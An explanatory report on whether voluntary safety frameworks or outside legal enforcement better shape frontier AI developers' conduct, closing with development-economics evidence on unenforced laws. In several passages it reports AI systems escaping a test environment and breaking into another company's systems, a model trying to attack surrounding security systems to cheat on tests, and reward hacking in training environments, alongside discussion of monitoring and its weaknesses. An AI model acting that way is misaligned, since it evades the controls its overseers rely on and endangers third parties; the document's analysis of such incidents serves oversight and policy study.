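# How legal enforcement and liability shape the safety behaviour of AI developers

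## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some laws define them by the amount of computing power they use in training. Most of these companies have written and published policies on how they will test their models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find them. At first, outsiders had little power to enforce these policies, but that has begun to change as legislators, attorneys general and private plaintiffs have taken an interest. The question is whether the policies by themselves change what developers do, or whether developers' conduct depends more on what outsiders can enforce.

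One of OpenAI's safety promises began as a voluntary commitment and later became legally enforceable. In September 2024 the company announced, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), that a committee of its board could delay the release of a model until safety concerns were dealt with. The board could withdraw this power, and the announcement gave nobody outside the company a say in the matter. In October 2025 OpenAI repeated the promise in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who agreed in return not to object to the company's restructuring. The memorandum left the committee's power over releases much the same, but OpenAI must now notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and the attorney general can take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

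### Safety frameworks and the conduct they cover

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. The frameworks usually set "if-then" conditions. If a model can do something dangerous, such as help a person of modest means make a biological weapon, then the developer must have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic's safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. In early versions of its framework, Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not get the safeguards ready in time.

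Five kinds of conduct matter most here, and all of them appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company tests its models before release for their ability to contribute to disasters, which it defines as including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. It monitors how people use the models after release. To protect the model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy), it encrypts them and requires several people to approve access. It commits to withholding a model whose remaining risk is too high. It also reports serious incidents to the authorities. In California, the deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review.

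Some developers now keep two frameworks. OpenAI wrote the one just described to satisfy European rules and SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. Its older Preparedness Framework still sets out its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework for regulators and a Responsible Scaling Policy that it describes as voluntary. The legal weight of a developer's promise may therefore depend on which document it is in.

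### Four kinds of outside pressure

Regulation imposes duties before anyone comes to harm. A health inspector can close a restaurant over a broken refrigerator even if no customer has fallen ill. Similarly, an AI regulator might require certain tests before release, or a licence before training.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist has to pay for the injuries, and other drivers who know this have one more reason to brake. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, therefore class liability as partly a response to harm and partly a way of preventing it. They also note that the developer pays the costs of complying with a regulation first and usually passes them on to its customers, whereas under liability the victim bears the loss first and must then try to recover it through proceedings that may be slow and expensive.

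A contract can put pressure on a company through terms the company has agreed to. A homeowner can hold back the last payment until the roof stops leaking, if the builder signed on those terms. Customers, investors, or a government that has something an AI developer wants can bargain for safety promises in the same way. The general duty to take care is wider, because a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with the company (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*).

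Because an insurer pays for the losses it covers, it has a reason to prevent them. A warehouse's insurer, for example, may refuse to cover fire damage until the owner installs sprinklers, or charge less once they are in. An insurer of AI developers could set conditions about testing or security for the same reason.

These pressures affect one another. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when a company breaks a safety statute and someone is hurt, courts often treat the breach as powerful evidence that the company was careless, and that they take a similar view of companies that ignore their industry's safety standards. If enough other developers adopted a precaution that began as one developer's voluntary promise, it could become part of the standard that judges and juries apply to them all.

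### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In an example that van der Merwe and colleagues gave in May 2024, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The owners of those machines would have to show that the developer had not taken reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Something similar happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

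Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Whether frontier AI could be added is an open question. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought it conceivable, but warned that courts rarely add to the list. A negligence trial focuses on the developer's tests, safeguards and internal warnings, while a strict liability trial is mainly about whether the activity caused the harm.

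Lawsuits can seek remedies other than compensation. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court. A civil penalty is money that a lawbreaker pays to the state. It requires no criminal conviction and is owed regardless of what victims recover. Government plaintiffs tend to ask for several remedies at once. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI pleaded both negligence and strict liability, and sought damages, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

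How much a penalty should worry a company depends on the odds of having to pay it. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment:

expected penalty = *p* × *F*

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a large developer that breaks its own framework under SB 53 faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Suppose, for illustration, that the attorney general has a one in ten chance of discovering a given violation and winning. The expected penalty is then at most $100,000, and a company that cared only about money would skip any precaution that cost more than that. Real companies care about other things too. A developer can lose customers and staff when a violation is published, and those losses may be far larger than the fine.

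### What "influences conduct more" means

A pressure influenced a developer if the developer would have acted differently without it. Anthropic (2026) claims that its Responsible Scaling Policy gave it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards, including classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated that set of safeguards in May 2025, after adopting the policy, but this sequence is not enough to establish the claim. The claim is true only if, without the policy, Anthropic would have built weaker classifiers, built them later, or not built them at all.

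A company worried enough about biological weapons to write such a policy might have built the classifiers without it. Fear of lawsuits could also have led the company to build them. Anthropic's staff know more about their own reasons than any outsider does, and in the same post they concede that other parts of the policy did not work as they had hoped. That concession makes their account more believable than plain advertising, although they are still judging their own work.

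The word "more" adds a second comparison, between the effect of a safety framework and the effect of outside enforcement. The same developer could be in any of four situations: with a framework only, with enforcement only, with both, or with neither. The effect of each measure is the difference between having only that measure and having neither. If the two effects simply added up, it would be easy to say which was larger.

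Often, the effects of a developer's own framework and of outside enforcement can't be measured separately and added together. When California's attorney general sues a developer for breaking its own framework, the case depends on both what the developer wrote and the statute that attaches a penalty to it. There would be no case without both, so it makes little sense to ask which did more. A better question is how conduct changes when somebody adds outside enforcement to an existing framework or removes that enforcement.

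### Documents, actions and outcomes

"Conduct" can also mean what a developer publishes, what it does, or what harm it avoids. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the next.

Documents are the easiest to study because anyone can read them, but they change quickly. Four editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, according to the company's list of versions. In the February edition, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. This weakened a promise about the future, but Williams and Freund found that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place. A reader who had only the text could mistake the change for an immediate drop in care. The loss of the commitment worried Williams and Freund less than it worried others, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and because the commitment had always included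 an escape clause that let the company relax its precautions if competitors did not match them.

A developer can also change what it does before it changes its written safety policy. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In other cases the policy is unchanged, but people dispute whether the developer followed it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model, and that OpenAI rejected the accusation. Settling such a dispute requires knowing what happened inside the company, and most of the people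 with that knowledge work there.

It is even harder to infer outcomes from developers' actions. A developer can take a precaution that fails, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its agents escaped a test environment meant to contain them. That failure came to light, but others might not. The disasters that safety frameworks chiefly concern are rare, so a year without one does not show whether a developer was careful or just lucky. Developers also cannot always tell how much danger there was to begin with. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not establish that the risk is high. Even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Most of the usable evidence is therefore about actions, and a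 claim that a law or policy has made the world safer needs further argument.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Comparing developers that have strong frameworks with developers that have weak ones may not show what the frameworks do. If developers with strong frameworks test more thoroughly, the frameworks might be the cause, but it might equally be that cautious managers write strict policies and also run thorough tests, which they would run with no policy at all. Comparisons of outside pressure can err in the opposite direction. Regulators and plaintiffs go after companies where something has gone wrong, so a developer under heavy legal pressure may look worse than its rivals even if the pressure is improving its behaviour.

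Comparing conduct before and after a law can also mislead, because legislators often copy what companies already do. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If so, near-perfect compliance in the law's first year would be very weak evidence that the law changed their behaviour, because the companies would have done most of it anyway. The law may still stop a developer from dropping a precaution later under competitive pressure. But we can't observe that effect until a developer wants to do less than the law requires.

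Another problem is that the relevant events happen close together. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 18 August OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and said it had paused some of its training. California served a subpoena in September and sued in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

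The August measures have several possible causes. One is the break-in, though OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to it. According to Axios, another is that OpenAI had determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own framework. If so, that would be evidence that the framework influenced the company's decision. Pressure from the attorneys general and the press may also have contributed. A lawsuit filed in November cannot have caused a decision announced in August, but the fear of a lawsuit could have.

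Causes were similarly hard to separate a year earlier, over children's use of ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was encouraged by steps OpenAI had taken after a lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had guided a teenager to suicide. By then Bonta had also spoken to the company's chief executive, and there were other reports of harm to children. OpenAI also had reason to keep Bonta content, because a month later it needed him not to object to its restructuring. Any one of these might have led OpenAI to act without the others.

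Economists usually estimate a rule's effect by comparing firms it applied to with firms it did not, or firms it reached at different times. There are about a dozen AI developers, and most sell in California and Europe, so they are subject to much the same laws at much the same time. This leaves almost no firms to compare them with. Other industries allow much better comparisons because inspectors and courts have dealt with thousands of firms over decades, but applying those results to AI requires arguing that a developer would respond as a factory or a bank does.

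## What company safety policies achieve without outside enforcement

A company that writes its own safety policy can also rewrite or ignore it. A published promise may still restrain the company's managers, because they can lose the trust of customers, officials and their own staff by breaking it.

### How a policy could bind the company that wrote it

Reputation is the most obvious restraint. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old promise to pause had some force of this kind, because releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. But this works only when outsiders notice the breach. They can easily see when a developer has released a model without publishing the test results it promised, but hardly any of them can see how well it guards its model weights.

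Employees see more of what a company does than outsiders can. A manager who wants to skip a test may have to explain why to engineers who have read the policy and take it seriously. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk assessments with staff who have regular clearance, to accept anonymous reports of violations, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Staff can also resign and say why. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, did so in October 2026. Such a resignation warns the public, but the company loses an internal critic. Managers also decide who works on safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic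 risks in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

A policy can also name the people who must approve a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" sign off each risk assessment. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it. At OpenAI, the board's safety committee has used its power over releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Neither the dates nor the reasons are public. Some of these delays may have come after October 2025, when the California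 attorney general gained a say over the committee's authority, so they are only weak evidence of what the committee would do without outside oversight.

### When one developer's safeguard depends on another's

A developer's rivals can strengthen or undermine its safety policy. Suppose developers A and B each have a safeguard that delays every release by two months. Both would like to keep their safeguards, because a disaster caused by either would hurt both, but neither wants to be the only one delaying releases. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. A's payoff comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

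| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A drops it** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its safeguard, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it, so A keeps it. If B drops its safeguard, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping it, so A drops it. The same is true for B. They may therefore settle into both keeping their safeguards or both dropping them. Both prefer the outcome where both keep them, but neither can bring it about alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

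A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B keeps its safeguard. Keeping its own safeguard is then worth 3*q* to A on average, and dropping it is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. A does better by keeping it when 3*q* > 1 + *q*, or when *q* is above one half. If B publishes a policy that A believes, *q* may rise above one half, and A will then keep a safeguard it would otherwise have dropped, even without the threat of a penalty.

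The more companies there are, the harder it is for any one of them to be confident that all the others will keep their safeguards. About a dozen developers have safety frameworks. If one developer will keep its safeguard only when the other eleven keep theirs, and each of those independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all eleven do is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%.

Competition can also be more intense than in the table. Suppose dropping the safeguard while the other developer kept it would attract enough customers to raise a developer's payoff from 2 to 4. Each would then do better by dropping its safeguard, whatever the other did, so both would end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round of it a promise to match the other side has no effect, because each developer gains by breaking it. An expected penalty of more than 1 for dropping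 the safeguard would lead both developers to keep it in either version of the game.

Real policies contain clauses that fit the assurance game. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserved the company's right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. It also promises to delay its own most capable models until they are as safe as its competitors', but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that it has contained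 catastrophic risk, so a single careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from that promise.

### What companies have disclosed and promised

Developers therefore need to know what their rivals are doing, and public information about this is patchy. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, on matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. It was hard to tell how the commitments had changed the companies' behaviour, as with earlier voluntary codes such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The White House had set up no way to monitor compliance.

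Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies using the companies' own publications, gathered by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and gave a company a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. They did not count leaks or press reports.

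The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

Those 11 companies scored zero because the researchers found no adequate document, but they may still have protected their weights. Except under the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence, and a security team has good reason not to describe its defences. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they had little to protect. The scores could also be too high, since a company might describe a practice on its website but follow it badly.

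The study has no comparison group of similar companies that did not sign, so even perfect information about the signatories' behaviour would not show what the commitments achieved. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge whether signing made a difference.

Safety frameworks are longer and more specific than the White House commitments, but most still leave the company a great deal of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, what it does about them and who is in charge. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic the highest at 34%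 and Cohere the lowest at 8%.

The benchmark is demanding because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to work out their practices. One of the study's co-authors was also the lead author of the proposal from which the criteria come. Comparing the companies with each other partly avoids these problems. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most developers could therefore promise much more without going beyond what competitors have already put in writing.

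Stelling and colleagues scored AI companies' written safety frameworks, and no company scored as much as 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they write about drastic steps like pausing development. This vagueness matters more than the scores, because a loose promise is difficult to break. Critics and employees can't point to a specific commitment the company has broken, so concern for its reputation puts little pressure on it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to holding them to account. They scored only what companies wrote, though, and a company with a thin document may take more care than it has promised.

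### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, the highest scorer in that study, had made one of the industry's clearest promises, to pause if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's reason for giving up the promise closely follows the table above. It argued that if one developer stopped to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to give up the promise in advance.

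Anthropic's old policy also created a conflict of interest. Once the company declared that a model had reached a capability threshold, it had to add expensive new safeguards or pause. The people judging whether a model had reached the threshold therefore worked for a company that would be much worse off if they said yes. This could influence even honest people, because test results are often ambiguous and somebody has to decide what they mean.

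The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures are now recommendations, including security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights, which Anthropic had previously listed among its own future commitments. The policy makes the same split for automated research, a threshold Anthropic defined in February as a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic recommends that developers who reach this threshold make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, examine its models'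 behaviour and publish the results.

Anthropic replaced the pause with more disclosure. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report, which covers its public models and some that it uses only internally, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. An outside reviewer must examine the report only if it covers a model above the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions.

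Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. They became more positive mainly because they thought the alternatives were worse. Keeping the promise and pausing would, by Anthropic's own account, have made it fall behind. Using the promise's escape clause instead would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred an open admission that Anthropic would not pause alone. They also valued its Risk Reports, because no other frontier developer was explaining its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

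Their objections are still serious. A real pause would have shown that a leading developer was frightened by its own model, and might have moved governments to act. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable and then releasing the model anyway will not have that effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now copy its retreat without its disclosure. Anthropic could also have kept more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap's goals. It still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact.

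Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called Anthropic's policy a plan of action because the company can change it at any time. The board must approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Changes have still not been rare. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to the rules on redaction and review, all made since the previous report.

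The collective-action argument is sound, but it supports a stronger measure than disclosure. If a developer can't keep a safeguard unless its rivals do, the remedy is for someone to require the safeguard of all of them. Anthropic accepts this and writes that having third parties govern all frontier developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. Williams and Freund thought that, in early 2026, Anthropic was doing less to bring about such rules than its own argument implied it should.

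### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra pause

The best evidence that a voluntary policy can constrain a company comes from OpenAI in August 2026. OpenAI's policy dates from December 2023, and its second version is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI uses it to track dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The policy has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". At Critical, the higher one, OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

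On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

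OpenAI's later posts help separate some of the possible causes of the August measures. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, so the pause is poor evidence that the framework influenced it. The extra monitoring of Astra is better evidence. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, now had to be monitored during reinforcement learning and during evaluations with tools. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended this monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Astra had played no part in the break-in, so the break-in alone does not explain the stricter treatment. The framework's threshold does explain it, although a prudent company might have monitored its most capable hacking model more closely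 without any framework.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves, and on 18 August many Astra projects were still on hold while OpenAI upgraded their security. The safeguards seem to have had some substance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

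By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. Not For Private Gain objects that nobody could check the conclusion about safeguards against the framework, because it specified none for Critical models. OpenAI had planned to write them later, before any model reached that level, and had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite saying it would review it at least once a year. It was therefore writing the standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it. The group also reads the framework as requiring OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reaches the Critical level, whereas the company stopped only some of the work and only for some weeks.

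The framework probably influenced OpenAI's conduct. The threshold gave managers a reason to stop and made it awkward to carry on as before. It had much less effect on how long they stopped or what they had to do before restarting, which the company decided for itself.

OpenAI has continued to slow some of its work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. It had also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. But by November OpenAI was under legal pressure from California, so these steps are weaker evidence of what a policy achieves on its own.

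Anthropic still took costly precautions in the same year, after dropping its promise to pause. In April 2026 it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them, such as tasks that let a model earn its reward by cheating, according to a Japanese trade report, ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also counts the delay of a model called Mythos among its expensive safety decisions. A company can therefore slow down without a written promise to do so. But faulty training environments also make for a worse product, so developers have a commercial reason to fix them, and the freeze is weaker evidence that a company would pause only to protect other people.

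### Outside review without legal power

Companies can make their promises more believable by letting outsiders check them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. The definition of accountability used in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) helps to show how far such reviews go. It requires that somebody can see what a company does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification is poor.

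*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They had much less faith in the safeguards, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

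The public would not otherwise have had this valuable information. It meets the first part of the definition and some of the second. But METR could not order Anthropic to improve its monitoring or to hold back a model until it had. METR can most directly influence what Anthropic writes. After an earlier review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of that report.

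In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much deeper access. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have also passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. This doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic avoided declaring it, because the speed of research is hard to measure. But disagreement over when a model has crossed a threshold has continued since the pause was removed, and Anthropic still makes the official decision. Anthropic also kept the right to redact the review, and the public version omits some of the findings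 that mattered most to METR's conclusions, although METR was free to disclose that they were missing.

Developers have also promised outsiders more access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that the leaders of several companies had signed an accord at the White House, committing to independent auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to take in "embedded evaluators", who at Anthropic would have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it for the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, but the accord is voluntary and the companies still choose who examines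 them.

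## Laws on paper and laws in practice: evidence from development economics

Laws are one remedy when companies can drop their own promises, but a government can pass a law and then do little to enforce it. Development economists have studied this problem for decades, because many poor countries have laws much like those of rich countries but benefit far less from them. They distinguish what a law requires on paper (de jure) from what happens in practice to people who break it (de facto).

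### Copying the form without the function

In the 1950s and 1960s, thinkers on both the left and the right believed that all countries were heading towards the same institutions, so they thought a poor country could get there faster by copying the laws and agencies of a richer one. The "law and development" movement applied this idea to legal systems, and its early champions later admitted that the results fell far short of their hopes. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, argue that aid agencies kept copying anyway because they confused what an institution looks like with what it does.

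Isomorphic mimicry, a term from the sociology of organisations, describes an organisation that adopts the outward form of a capable one, such as its laws, departments or buildings, and gains legitimacy from the resemblance even though it does not do the job. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse and jail. The courthouse was used only twice in its first year and the jail held a handful of inmates, while magistrates rarely visited and a backlog of 800 cases grew. Mozambique rewrote its public finance laws and installed an advanced information system. By donors' criteria, only South Africa and Mauritius had better systems in Africa. But Mozambique averaged a B for its formal rules and a C for how officials carried them out, and the officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

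India's schools show how long such a gap can last. In 1996 researchers found that 48% of teachers were absent from rural schools in the states they surveyed. In 2001 the government began a national programme that raised budgets, hired and trained teachers, and improved buildings. Enrolment rose, but when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absent teachers was again 48%.

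An organisation can earn support by getting results or by resembling organisations that people already admire. Donors can easily count training sessions and new statutes, but they find it much harder to tell whether a court settles disputes fairly. An agency that has copied the right form may therefore keep its funding for years without getting results, even if everyone involved is honest. Copying works well for something like a vaccine, which does the same thing everywhere, but badly for work such as teaching or running courts, where thousands of people have to use their judgement in individual cases.

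Pritchett and colleagues chose these three cases because they knew them well, so the cases illustrate mimicry but do not show how common it is. Institutions also sometimes take on their form before they start to function, so a courthouse that is empty in its first year might be busy in its tenth.

### The transplant effect

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, studied what countries that had made foreign law work had in common. They divided 49 countries into ten "origins", such as England, France and the United States, which had largely developed their own legal systems, and 39 "transplants", which had imported theirs, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They called a transplant receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan was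 receptive. It introduced Western law gradually from the 1870s, first drafting codes on the French model and then choosing a mainly German one that left room for local custom. Colombia, by contrast, copied Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly, and its few changes showed little understanding of how they would affect business.

To measure how well each legal system worked, Berkowitz and colleagues combined five survey ratings from 1980 to 1995, covering the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. After controlling for the family of law a country had imported and whether it belonged to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, they found that the 28 unreceptive transplants scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Receptive transplants did about as well as origins. Yet the groups' legal protections for shareholders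 and creditors were similar on paper, with no statistically significant difference in 19 of 22 comparisons.

They call the disadvantage of unreceptive countries the transplant effect. It had no direct link with income, but it had a large indirect one through the quality of legal institutions. An unreceptive transplant lowered the index by 3.017 points, and each point went with a difference of 0.329 in the logarithm of income per person:

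0.329 × (−3.017) ≈ −1.0

A fall of 1.0 in the natural logarithm of income means that income is about 63% lower. Berkowitz and colleagues' explanation is that people use a law, and pay for courts to apply it, only if it makes sense to them. Judges and lawyers also apply a rule badly when they do not understand its purpose.

### Passing a law and enforcing it

Insider trading means buying or selling shares using confidential information. It makes shares less attractive to other investors, who may demand a higher return for holding them. This return is the company's cost of equity, which should fall if a ban on insider trading works.

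Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, studied all 103 countries that had stock markets. Of these, 87 had banned insider trading, but only 38 had prosecuted anyone for it. Before 1990, 34 had bans and nine had prosecuted anyone. After controlling for several other influences, they found that the cost of equity did not change when a country introduced its law, but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

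An unenforced law may even do harm. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) found in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* that the cost of equity rose in some countries that banned insider trading but did not enforce the ban. One possible reason is that scrupulous insiders obey the law and stop trading, which leaves more of the profit to unscrupulous insiders.

The text of a law may still matter. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* reports that countries with stricter laws generally had more accurate share prices and markets where shares were easier to buy and sell. But countries that write strict laws may also enforce them more, so this is weak evidence that strict wording works without enforcement.

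Enforcement also matters in rich countries. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2023), in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, studied 530 investigations by the American securities regulator and used two events that raised the penalties insiders could expect. When legal risk was higher, insiders traded less aggressively and saved their trading for more valuable tips. The study covers only people who broke the law, so its data can't be used to measure how many others the penalties deterred altogether.

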